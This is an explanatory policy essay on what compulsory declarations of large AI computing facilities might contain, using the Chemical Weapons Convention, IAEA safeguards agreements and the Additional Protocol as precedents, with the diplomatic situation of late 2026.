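# Declaring large AI development facilities: what a declaration should contain, and whether those with nothing to declare should have to say so

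## What is a facility declaration, and why propose one for AI?

A facility declaration is a compulsory report of the places where a sensitive activity takes place. A treaty or law specifies who must file it, what it must contain and who may check it. The declarant (whoever must file) is a state under a treaty, and a company or site operator under national law. States already file such reports on chemical plants and nuclear material. Researchers have drafted agreements that would extend the practice to the large computing sites where companies build advanced AI systems, but as of early December 2026 no treaty appears to require this.

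A facility declaration has more in common with a tax return than with a diplomatic declaration. It is a signed statement of facts and dates, and it can turn out to be false. The word causes some confusion because diplomats also use it for statements of intent. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, a political text on securing the supply chains behind AI (A News, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). Four days later Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued a "peace declaration" in Shenzhen, which Putin acknowledged would force nobody to comply (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

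### How a declaration works

Suppose a treaty makes every site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declarable. (An H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and an H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one of them.) The condition that makes a site declarable, here the 10,000 figure, is called the trigger. Country A reports one site, giving its address and operator, and says it has had 40,000 H100-equivalents running since March. Inspectors count the racks there and compare the count with purchase records and the electricity meter. If they find 60,000, A has filed a false declaration. Some months later, satellite photographs show another large building with its own electrical substation, and inspectors find 15,000 H100-equivalents inside. A has broken the treaty by not declaring this second site, whatever the chips were computing.

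The main attraction of a declaration is that nobody needs to prove that A carried out a forbidden computation. The operator might have deleted the files that would prove it, but a hall full of unreported chips is hard to explain away. A could also refuse to let inspectors in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND that had not yet been peer reviewed, points to the approach used in nuclear agreements. Inspectors can presume that a party that refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation, and the agreement can make the refusal itself a violation.

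Nuclear inspectors check whether a declaration is correct, meaning that what it contains is true, and complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing that should be declared. They can test correctness by visiting the declared sites, but to test completeness they have to search a whole territory for undeclared ones, and they can never quite finish that search.

For AI, a declaration that lists every data centre can still be incomplete. Under the scheme that Baker and colleagues set out, verification has to show both that the declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. An undeclared use can sit in a hidden data centre, in a large scattered collection of chips, or in a known data centre whose operator reported the building but not one of the jobs running in it. The list of buildings would therefore have to come with some account of the computing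 done in them.

### What large AI development consists of

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that computers adjust by processing data. A training run is a computation that sets or changes these parameters. It uses specialised chips, which engineers connect by the thousands into a cluster so that they can share one job. A data centre is the building, or group of buildings, that houses clusters and supplies them with power and cooling. A data centre can hold several clusters, and one job can run across more than one data centre.

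The usual measure of a training run is the number of floating-point operations in it, or FLOP: single steps of arithmetic. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion of them per second at 16-bit precision, a common number format for training. Real jobs reach only part of that speed; 40 per cent is a reasonable figure for illustration. Ten thousand H100s running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) then give

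10,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Twenty thousand chips reach the same total in 45 days, and one thousand chips need about two and a half years. Chip count and operating time together therefore limit the size of any run a site could have completed, so an inspector can infer much less from a chip count without dates.

The chips do several kinds of work. In pre-training, a model learns from a large amount of text and other data, mostly by predicting the next piece of it. Post-training then adjusts the model's parameters to make it useful, using worked examples, human or automated feedback, and trial and error on tasks. The developer then runs the finished model for its users, which is called inference. The same chips can often do all of this, so an operator may build a data centre for inference and train models in it a few months later without altering the building. This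 makes it hard to record a single purpose for a facility on a declaration form.

AI agents make that box even harder to fill in. An agent is a program built around a finished model that carries out a task over many steps. An agent assigned to AI research can write code, launch experiments and read the results. From outside, much of this work looks like ordinary inference, in which a model answers a stream of requests, but it may produce a better way to train the next model.

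### Sites, runs, chips and organisations

"Declaring AI development" could mean filing a declaration about a developer, a data centre, a model or a set of chips, and in practice these often don't correspond one to one. For example, a developer might rent half of a data centre from a cloud company and train one model partly there and partly in a building abroad, using chips that belong to a finance firm.

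The cloud company would file the facility declaration, giving the address, capacity and power supply. It might not include the developer's name unless the form asked for tenants. The developer would declare the training run, covering both buildings, the dates and the total FLOP. This would describe the activity people worry about, but an inspector with nothing else would have little to compare it with. The finance firm could declare its stock of chips. That record would still track the chips if somebody moved them, but it wouldn't show how they were used. The developer could also declare itself as an organisation, stating who runs it, what it researches and where it rents capacity. Of the four declarations, only this one would cover a group with forty researchers and no hardware of its own.

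Facilities are more practical to inspect than training runs, chips or companies because they stay in one place, so inspectors can return to them. Runs end, chips are moved, and companies change their names, and checks on all of them tend to lead back to a building with an electricity meter. This supports basing a declaration on the site and attaching the other information to it, more than it supports declaring sites alone.

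### Why computing sites are easier to declare than research

A cluster of 40,000 H100s needs roughly 50 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, about as much as tens of thousands of homes. It also needs a building, a grid connection and many traceable purchases. By contrast, an engineer can copy a program or a trained model onto a few disks, or explain an idea for a better training method in a conversation. Researchers commonly test such ideas on small numbers of chips before anyone pays for a large run, so much AI research leaves hardly any physical trace that a declaration could refer to.

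Researchers who study verification have mostly accepted this limit. Baker and colleagues confine themselves to the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, partly to leave smaller activities alone. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, make deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still conclude that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years, given serious effort. They are much less hopeful about detailed rules for mobile devices that contain AI, especially in weapons. Their conclusion about data centres also depends on equipment that has yet to be built and installed, including a mutually verified data centre for running checks without exposing secrets.

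A data centre's size does not show what it is used for. According to the Lowy Institute's September 2026 commentary *AI needs trust*, Australia hosts 160 data centres, with 90 more in development, but has no frontier models (models at the leading edge of capability) of its own. A duty to report "data centres" would presumably cover many buildings that have nothing to do with advanced AI, so the duty needs a trigger. The commentary also cites early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help to distinguish training from other computation. If this holds up at scale, inspectors could check a facility's declared purpose from outside the server hall.

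A fixed trigger in a treaty would become outdated as undeclared research produced better methods. These methods reduce the FLOP needed for a given level of ability, so a site too small to declare in one year may be able to do a few years later what only declared sites could do before.

The Lowy Institute commentary gives the standard argument for declarations. Under an agreement that caps the computing power used to train new models, a signatory that cannot check on the others has reason to assume that they are cheating, and then to cheat as well. Declarations give inspectors a place to start checking. They also narrow the search for undeclared sites, which partly answers the sceptic's objection that only honest states would file. A list by itself catches nobody, but once inspectors can cross off the declared buildings, any other site with the power supply of a large cluster needs an explanation,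 and a state that hid the site will not have an innocent one ready.

Simple facts about sites are also easier to verify with today's tools. Baker and colleagues expect that monitoring through the chips themselves, or through devices attached to them, will be possible to evade until research has advanced a good deal; whistleblower programmes and interviews are closer to ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, reaches a similar view in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, which says that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites. Inspectors and satellites can confirm that a building exists, roughly how big it is and whether it is running, but they are poorly placed to confirm which model the operator trained in it.

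Even an entirely true declaration would not make any model safer. Baker and colleagues note of technical rules in general that showing a party obeys a rule is different from showing that the rule reduces the risk. They also warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power.

### The diplomatic position in late 2026

Governments asked for more oversight of AI in the autumn of 2026, and verification came up repeatedly. On 21 September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint statement with the names of 22 leaders and ministers. It calls on companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access. It also calls on UN member states to explore an international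 institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, as A News reported in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

The comparison hints at facility declarations, because that agency's inspectors work from what states declare. But the statement contains nothing on reporting facilities. It is also not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by the following day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). An agreement on large computing sites would lose much of its purpose without the United States and China.

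At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked for verification systems that would let states see what frontier models can do and check each other's commitments. He also proposed a system for reporting serious incidents, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026).

The United States and China agreed in September to hold their own "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed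 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither measure would require the two countries to declare facilities. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, and The Korea Times' report on the meeting mentioned AI only in Trump's remark that they had agreed guardrails were good.

The closest thing to a reporting commitment is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by Government.nl. Nine states, including France, Britain and Japan, signed it on 9 November, along with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and the signatories as a group commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning. These commitments concern models and incidents, so a government could receive all these disclosures and still not know where the large clusters are.

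On 24 November, the UN secretary-general asked states to set up safeguards within a year, according to the Euronews headline *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to conclude an AI "pact" at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, though few people know what form it would take, according to *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, Enikos.gr's Greek summary of reporting by Politico. No official proposal for declaring AI facilities had come to light by early December 2026.

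Anyone drafting a declaration must decide what it should contain. The obvious candidates are a site's purpose, nature, operating period and effects (the models, risks, incidents and physical burdens it produces), and each requires the declarant to do some work and give up some secrecy. An entry is worth requiring if a checker can use it, either because other evidence would expose a false answer or because a true answer reveals something a satellite photograph cannot. The drafter must also decide whether a state or company with no such facility may stay silent or has to file a null declaration, a signed statement that it has nothing to report. Because there is no AI regime to observe, the evidence has to come from older treaties, existing reporting duties in national law and the drafts.

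## What does the Chemical Weapons Convention make states declare?

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It entered into force in April 1997, and its members report to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an inspection body in The Hague. The convention is a useful precedent for AI because of how it treats ordinary industry. Factories that make ink, pesticides and plastics handle substances that a weapons programme could also use, so the drafters had to cover a large legal industry as well as a handful of weapons sites.

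The treaty's duties under Article III cover weapons programmes, including those that ended decades ago, and those under Article VI cover legal work on toxic chemicals.

### Weapons and weapons factories

The OPCW's official text of *Article III* gives a state 30 days after the treaty enters into force for it to declare whether it has chemical weapons and, if so, exactly where and how many. The state must also report old and abandoned weapons, any transfers of weapons since 1 January 1946, and the chemicals it keeps for riot control. It may leave out weapons that it buried on its own territory before 1977 or dumped at sea before 1985. Section *A. Declarations* of the Verification Annex, a technical appendix to the treaty, requires geographical coordinates for each weapons store and a site diagram that marks the bunkers.

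A state must also declare every chemical weapons production facility it has had since 1 January 1946, including any it has since demolished. The treaty text in *The Schedule*, published by India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), defines such a facility as equipment designed, built or used for the last stage of making a warfare agent or for filling munitions, along with the building that houses it. The definition excludes plants that can make less than a tonne a year.

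Suppose a factory made mustard gas from 1951 to 1957 and now makes detergent. Part V of the annex, in the OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, lists what its government must report. The government must name every owner and operator since 1946 and give the factory's location down to the building number. It must also give the date construction finished and the dates of any changes that significantly altered the process. For the mustard gas, it must report the chemical name, structural formula, registry number, tonnes made, and dates manufacture began and stopped, along with the plant's capacity in tonnes a year. Because the factory is still standing, the government must add a site diagram, a process flow diagram and an inventory of buildings, specialised equipment and spare parts. Under present status, it must give the last date of production,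 the date of the switch to detergent and the modifications the switch required.

These entries can be checked against one another. If the factory could make 500 tonnes a year and ran for six years, it made at most 3,000 tonnes, and the government must be able to account for whatever the factory made. OPCW inspectors have all of these figures to test by their first visit, which takes place between 90 and 120 days after the treaty enters into force for the state.

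### The thin entry for research sites

Article III(1)(d) requires a state to specify the "precise location, nature and general scope of activities" of any facility or establishment designed, constructed or used since 1 January 1946 "primarily for development of chemical weapons". The duty expressly covers laboratories and test sites.

The government could therefore declare the laboratory that worked out how to make the mustard gas by giving its address, calling it a research laboratory, and adding that its staff studied synthesis and toxicity. The government wouldn't have to give dates of operation, name the chemicals, describe the equipment or say what the building is used for now. The entry for a laboratory that closed in 1960 could be identical to the entry for one still operating when the treaty took effect.

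For weapons and production facilities, Article III refers states to detailed lists in the Verification Annex, but it refers to no list for research sites. The treaty also requires states to destroy their production facilities and open them to inspectors, while Articles III to VI impose neither duty for research sites as such. An inspector can therefore confirm that a declared laboratory exists, but the declaration contains few other details to check.

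The text gives no reason for this difference. One plausible reason is that factories produce weapons by the tonne, so closing them removes most of the immediate danger. Governments may also have worried that a full account of weapons research would help others repeat it.

The word "primarily" narrows the duty further. Article II, which contains most of the treaty's definitions, defines neither "primarily" nor "development". A defence research centre might have 500 staff, of whom 40 work on nerve agents in a separate building. That building would exist primarily for weapons, but the centre as a whole would not. Since the duty applies to a "facility or establishment", a government that wanted to avoid declaring the building could treat the whole centre as the facility. It is also unclear over what period primary use should be judged. If a laboratory developed weapons for three years and pesticides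 for the next forty, a government could argue that the laboratory's primary use since 1946 was pesticides.

The definition of a production facility does not include the word "primarily", so a factory that made nerve agent for one month in 1955 qualifies if its capacity was large enough, whatever it made the rest of the time. The treaty permits work on protection against chemical weapons. A laboratory that makes small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks is therefore not developing weapons in the treaty's sense, and the state does not have to declare it under Article III(1)(d).

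### Four tiers of legal industry

Under Article II, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, farming or protection against toxic chemicals, and holds types and amounts that fit that purpose. Intentions are hard to inspect, so the duties under Article VI depend on which chemical a plant handles and how much of it. A factory manager can therefore tell, without judging anyone's motives, whether the site must be declared.

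The treaty sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents such as sarin and some of their closest precursors, which have few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 consists mostly of precursors that industry uses in modest amounts. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as triethanolamine, an ingredient in cosmetics. A separate category, "other chemical production facilities", covers much of the rest of the organic chemical industry.

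The table draws on three sources: the treaty's rules on Schedule 2, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*; the guidance for governments in the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022); and the account of Schedule 1 in Tanzman and Kellman's *Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2000). In all four tiers, states report on the past year within 90 days of its end.

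| Tier | What makes a site declarable | What the state reports | Notice of plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Making the chemical at an approved facility | Location, detailed technical description, detailed account of the year's activities | 90 days before the year begins; 180 days before a new facility starts work |
| Schedule 2 | Making, processing or consuming more than 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne (depending on the chemical) in any of the past three years, or planning to next year | Site and building, main activities, capacity, exact amounts, purpose | 60 days before the year begins |
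| Schedule 3 | Making more than 30 tonnes last year, or planning to next year | Site, main activities, range of output, purpose | 60 days before the year begins |
| Other chemical production facilities | Making more than 200 tonnes of organic chemicals last year, or more than 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Site, main activities, range of output | None |

Tanzman and Kellman list only the name, location and main activities for a Schedule 3 site, but the OPCW's forms also have codes for output and purpose.

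The last row has a lower limit for phosphorus, sulphur and fluorine because the best-known warfare agents contain these elements, and a plant that can handle them safely is closer to being able to make such agents. Plants that make only explosives or only hydrocarbons are exempt. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) notes that the declaration thresholds for Schedule 2 are one-tenth of the inspection thresholds. When a site falls between the two, the OPCW knows it exists and can see it growing, but doesn't send routine inspectors.

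Most declared sites belong to the bottom tier. India declared 680 sites in 2023, according to NACWC figures. Two handled Schedule 1 chemicals, 36 handled Schedule 2 and 40 handled Schedule 3. The remaining 602, or 89 per cent, were other chemical production facilities.

A short form reduces the work for those 602 sites, but it also leads to unnecessary inspections. Some governments declare sites that they needn't, such as factories that only mix ingredients they have bought. The bottom-tier form contains so little information that the OPCW usually finds the mistake only after it has sent inspectors. It attributes a large share of its unnecessary inspections in this tier to such errors. An extra line naming the chemicals made, which some governments already supply voluntarily, would let the OPCW catch some of these mistakes before sending inspectors.

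### Small laboratories

States may make Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. They must do most of this work at one approved small-scale facility, with limited exceptions for other approved sites. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes are exempt from declaration and inspection, according to the OPCW's *General Obligations Under the Chemical Weapons Convention and Related Tasks* (2002). The exemption does not cover protective work, the purpose a military laboratory would be most likely to claim.

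The exemption keeps universities and hospitals out of the system, even though a hundred grams of nerve agent could kill many people. It also means the system can miss a small group with a laboratory and bad intentions. The treaty's reporting duties suit programmes on the scale of a state. The WTO's *International export regulations and controls* gives one tonne as the most Schedule 1 material that a state may acquire in total at any time through transfers. A laboratory making just under the exemption's limit of 100 grams a year would need about 10,000 years to produce that much.

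### Ranges instead of exact amounts

For Schedule 3 and the bottom tier, a state reports output as a code for a range of tonnages. Suppose one range runs from 200 to 1,000 tonnes. If a Schedule 3 plant planned to make 300 tonnes but makes 900, the state doesn't have to file anything new, because it must correct its plans only when output moves into a higher range. Competitors who saw the declaration would learn roughly how large the plant is, but not how its sales are going.

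Schedule 2 sites report specific amounts, rounded to three figures under the OPCW's rules. They must also say when in the coming year they expect to make the chemical, but the OPCW asks for this only to within about three months.

Governments also file national totals for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, with imports and exports broken down by country. A state that exported 25 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to one country can write "<30 tonnes", because 30 tonnes is the declaration threshold. The OPCW compares each export with the matching import. The two figures often differ for ordinary reasons, such as a shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January, so the two countries count it in different years.

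Ranges make such comparisons less precise, since two accounts can differ by hundreds of tonnes and still have the same code. That is tolerable for a bulk chemical with thousands of legitimate users, but would be less so for a Schedule 2 precursor, because a few missing tonnes could matter.

### One year at a Schedule 2 plant

Thiodiglycol is a solvent for inks and dyes, and a chemist can turn it into mustard gas in one step. It is in the part of Schedule 2 with a one-tonne declaration threshold. Suppose a plant made eight tonnes in 2026 and its managers expect to make nine in 2027. The company sends its figures to its government, which files a declaration with the OPCW.

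The first declaration about 2027 is due by 2 November 2026. It includes the owner's name, the address, the building number, the plant's main activities, its capacity (say, 20 tonnes a year) and whether it makes only thiodiglycol. The planned output is 9.00 tonnes, to be made between February and April. The company lists the purpose as selling six tonnes to a domestic ink maker and exporting three tonnes to a named country.

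In August 2027 a customer orders four more tonnes for September. This takes the plant outside the period and above the amount it declared, so the government has to file again at least five days before production starts. The new total of 13 tonnes also passes the ten-tonne threshold for routine inspection of this kind of Schedule 2 site.

In the last declaration, due by 30 March 2028, the state reports the 12.6 tonnes the plant actually made and the amount exported. It also includes that tonnage in its national total. An inspector can then check the plan, the amendment and the final figure against each other, the plant's records and the import that the customer's country reported. Inspectors must give at least 48 hours' notice and may stay for up to 96 hours. They take samples to look for undeclared scheduled chemicals.

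The government will also have reported on 2026 and submitted its plans for 2028. Because the trigger covers the previous three years, a company can't avoid declaration by pausing production for a year. If the plant made no more thiodiglycol after 2027, the site would still be declarable until the end of 2030.

The August amendment is the declaration states are most likely to fail to file. The OPCW complains that governments often file such changes late, and in many cases it learns of them only from the next annual report or an inspection. Tanzman and Kellman warn that if many states file late or carelessly, a serious violation may be "lost in the noise".

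### What transfers to AI

An AI agreement could largely copy these tiers. Sites just above the declaration threshold might report an address, an operator and a range of computing capacity, while much larger ones would report exact capacity and planned training runs. The agreement could also set the declaration threshold below the inspection threshold, as the Convention does, because data centres grow in stages and inspectors would want to know about a site before it is large enough to inspect. The OPCW's wasted visits are a reason to make even the bottom-tier form detailed enough to expose an obvious mistake.

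The purpose codes are better suited to AI than their name suggests. In a Schedule 2 declaration, they mostly record whether the chemical went into another product on the site, to a buyer at home, or abroad. No one has to declare that the use is peaceful. A data centre could likewise report whether its computing went to the operator's own training runs, to named tenants or to users of a finished model, and contracts and invoices could show that an answer was false.

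Reports on past and planned activity would work the same way, since a training run that appears in the annual report but not in the plan would need to be explained. The three-month windows might need to be shorter, though, because operators can quickly switch a cluster from inference to training.

The word "primarily" would create a loophole in an AI treaty. If the treaty covered only data centres used primarily to develop advanced models, an operator could use 45 per cent of an enormous site for training and 55 per cent for inference, and report nothing. The rule for weapons factories, under which any use for making weapons counts once the plant is large enough, would close that loophole.

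The larger difficulty is that AI models, unlike chemicals, have no fixed identity. Thiodiglycol has one structural formula and one registry number, and two competent laboratories testing the same drum should agree on what is in it. A developer can alter a model with a few more days of training, and no test settles whether the result is the same model or a new one. Lists of named models would also go out of date quickly, whereas the convention's members first amended their chemical schedules in 2019, 22 years after the treaty entered into force.

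A chemical also has a mass. If a plant buys enough raw material to make 13 tonnes and can account for only nine, someone has to explain the other four. Copying a model leaves the original intact, so there is no shortfall to reveal the copy. Counting FLOP doesn't solve this, because it is like recording how many hours a chemical plant's reactors ran instead of what they made. The entry for capacity is easier to adapt to AI than the entry for output. The treaty measures a plant's capacity as its output under ideal conditions, and a data centre has a close equivalent in its number of chips multiplied by their rated speed.

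The exemption for small laboratories also depends on mass. Ten thousand exempt laboratories would have to pool a year's work to produce a tonne of nerve agent, and somebody would probably notice. By contrast, a small AI laboratory that found a much better training method could send it to the country's largest data centre the same day.

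## What do nuclear and biological agreements make states declare about facilities and research?

Like the chemical treaty, nuclear agreements began with substances that inspectors can weigh. For 25 years the standard text covered a research laboratory only if it used uranium, plutonium or thorium, so a state could develop machines for making bomb material in a building it did not have to declare. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention instead exchange forms on research programmes, staff and laboratories, but the forms have no entry for how much of any microbe a laboratory holds.

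### The nuclear accounts

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that none of their nuclear material goes into bombs. The agency checks through accounting and inspection, together called safeguards, and each state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with it. These agreements follow a model, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), known as INFCIRC/153.

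A state's first declaration under a nuclear safeguards agreement lists all the nuclear material the agreement covers, which excludes uranium still in a mine or an ore mill. If the agreement enters into force on 10 March, the state reports the material as it stood on 31 March, and the report is due by 30 April. The IAEA uses this initial report to draw up an inventory and can send inspectors to verify it. North Korea's report failed this verification in 1992.

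After that, the state keeps running accounts. Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 10,000 kg of uranium, receives 4,000 kg and ships 3,500 kg. Its books should show 10,500 kg. If the staff measure everything and find 10,480 kg, the state reports the missing 20 kg as "material unaccounted for", and inspectors judge whether measurement error could explain it. A false description of what the factory does would probably show up in these figures eventually.

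The model text leaves one large gap by letting a state take material out of safeguards for a military use that the treaty does not ban, such as fuelling a submarine. The state must tell the IAEA how much material is involved and, as far as possible, how long it will be out of safeguards, but it need not reveal anything classified about the military work. Governments would presumably want a similar exception for military data centres, where it would weaken oversight more. The IAEA at least knows how many kilograms have left safeguards, but a data centre exempted for a year would return with the same chips, so counting them would not show what it had trained.

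### What a state says about each facility

A nuclear "facility" is a reactor, a processing plant, a separate storage installation, or any other place that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material (a weight adjusted for enrichment). The IAEA model agreement requires the state to provide "design information" for each facility, starting with its name, address and "general character, purpose, nominal capacity and geographic location". The state must also describe the layout, the route nuclear material takes through the building, the main equipment that handles it, and the procedures for measuring it.

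The first few entries in a declaration can be very short. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), the agency's June report on Iran, describes the Tehran Research Reactor as a 5-megawatt reactor that uses fuel enriched to 20 per cent. Staff use it for research, training and irradiating various materials. An inspector can use this information to estimate what fuel should go in and what should come out.

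Declaring a facility's purpose is less useful when the facility does many things. The same report lists Iran's Jabr Ibn Hayan Multipurpose Laboratories, where Iran carried out plutonium separation experiments in the 1990s. "Multipurpose research" would have been an accurate description of the building at the time, but it would not have helped inspectors find the plutonium work. An AI company that declared a data centre's purpose as "cloud computing" would tell inspectors equally little.

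The model text limits the IAEA to the minimum information it needs for safeguards. If a state regards a drawing as particularly sensitive, inspectors examine it on the state's premises and leave it there. The drafters chose entries that would be useful to inspectors. For example, inspectors need the layout to decide where to measure material and put cameras and seals.

The model has no entry for the dates on which a facility opened or closed. The forms that states use can add some dates. For example, the US questionnaire for *Spent Fuel Encapsulation Plants*, which seal used reactor fuel into containers, has a space for a date of operation. Dates also matter less here than they do for an old chemical weapons factory, because the state reports each change in a facility's stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happens. These reports provide a dated record of a working fuel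 factory's activity.

A state must report relevant modifications early enough for inspectors to adapt. Draft UK government regulations (2026) go further and treat some changes almost as new construction. An operator that decided to change a site's purpose, type, category of nuclear material or design capacity would have to declare preliminary design information for a "repurposed facility". A similar rule for AI would cover a data centre that switched from inference to training.

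### Declaring a plant before it exists

The 1972 model leaves the deadline for declaring new facilities to "subsidiary arrangements", technical terms that the IAEA and each state agree separately. The original deadline, in a provision called Code 3.1, was normally 180 days before the facility was due to receive nuclear material. Under that deadline, a government that began digging in 2021 and planned to bring in uranium on 1 July 2027 could wait until the start of January 2027 to declare the plant, which would be nearly complete by then.

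The version now in use, modified Code 3.1, requires a state to send design information as soon as it decides to build or authorises construction, whichever comes first, and to supply more detail as the design and construction proceed. This also makes hidden construction easier to punish. If inspectors discover an undeclared, half-built plant, the state has already missed a deadline, whereas under the old rule the plant could have been legal.

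Iran accepted the new rule in 2003 but told the IAEA in a letter of 29 March 2007 that it was going back to the old one. The agency's legal adviser told its board, in a statement published by the IAEA (2009), that neither side can change or suspend the arrangements without the other's agreement. In September 2009, the world learned that Iran was building an enrichment plant near Qom. The United States claimed that construction had begun before March 2007, which would put Iran in breach of a rule it still accepted at the time. The Carnegie Endowment (2009), a research institute, argued that the date did not affect the charge of non-compliance, because Iran had no right to drop the rule alone.

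Iran disputes that modified Code 3.1 is a safeguards obligation. In *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), its mission to the IAEA counts the code among the voluntary measures that Iran took on under the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran stopped applying these measures in February 2021 because the United States had left the deal and, in Iran's view, the European parties had not kept their side of it.

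The text favours the IAEA, because the model agreement provides for changes to subsidiary arrangements "by agreement between the Agency and the State". Iran had also accepted the rule twelve years before the deal existed. Even so, according to the IAEA, Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive agreement that does not apply the rule. Iranian officials have announced plans for several new reactors, but the agency has not received early design information for any of them. In June 2026 the IAEA's board stressed the duty again in a resolution (IAEA, 2026). Three months later, a joint statement to the board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (UK government, 2026), complained that Iran was still developing new facilities without following the rule.

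Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day but never went, because Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, Reuters, 2026). Whatever the declaration contained, it gave inspectors without access little they could use beyond a name and a city.

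The IAEA's board voted in September 2026 to report Iran to the UN Security Council over its safeguards failures, chiefly its refusal to let inspectors into bombed sites. Russia and China opposed the vote, and the council is unlikely to act, according to *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (Arms Control Association, 2026). No treaty wording would have solved that problem, but an AI treaty could avoid the legal part of the dispute by putting the deadline for declaring new sites in its main text, so that no government could later call it voluntary.

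### Research and equipment without nuclear material

The 1972 model leaves out plants such as Iran's heavy-water plant at Khondab. Heavy water is used in some reactors that are good at making plutonium, but it is not itself nuclear material. The plant is therefore not a "nuclear facility", as the agency states in its report on Iran. A centrifuge workshop falls outside the definition for the same reason, as long as nobody brings uranium into it.

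The Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement, covers places like these. It aims to give the IAEA grounds to conclude that a country has no undeclared nuclear activities, as well as no missing material. Article 2 of the standard text, *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (IAEA, 1997), or INFCIRC/540, lists what the state must declare.

Article 2.a(i) covers research and development that relates to the nuclear fuel cycle but involves no nuclear material. The fuel cycle is the chain of processes that includes uranium enrichment, reactors and the reprocessing of used fuel. The state gives the location and a general description of the work. The definition covers the development of a process or system and excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research", along with medical and agricultural applications.

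The protocol gives no test for where basic science ends and declarable development begins. Measuring how uranium atoms absorb light is presumably basic science, while using those measurements to design a laser for separating uranium isotopes is declarable development, even before the laser has been tested on uranium. The line would be harder to draw in AI research, where someone with an idea for a better training method can often try it the same day.

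The research entry contains nearly as little detail as the chemical treaty's entry for old weapons laboratories. It includes no staff numbers, budget or dates. But the IAEA can ask the state to clarify the entry, and can request access to the location to resolve a question or an inconsistency. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means.

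Article 2.a(iii) requires a map of each nuclear site and a description of every building on it, including the building's use and, if they aren't obvious from that, its contents. This covers even a warehouse next to the reactor. Inspectors already on the site can ask to see any part of it at two hours' notice, and sometimes less. The IAEA can also ask about places outside the site that it thinks might be connected with the work there (Article 2.b(ii)). A similar rule for a large data centre campus would cover halls that the operator describes as storage.

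Under Article 2.a(iv), the state describes the scale of operations at each place where any of 15 listed activities is carried out. Most of these involve making specialised equipment or materials, such as centrifuge rotor tubes, reactor control rods, very pure graphite and heavy water. The drafters chose the activities to cover chokepoints in the fuel cycle, according to *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (VCDNP, 2022), from a disarmament research centre in Vienna. Without this kind of information, inspectors can lose track of equipment. The IAEA has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, and says it can no longer tell how many centrifuges the country has.

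For AI, the obvious counterpart is a declaration by the makers of advanced chips and the firms that assemble them into servers. A list of such equipment would need frequent revision. The protocol allows its list to be revised fairly quickly, since the IAEA's board can amend it on the advice of a group of experts and the change takes effect four months later.

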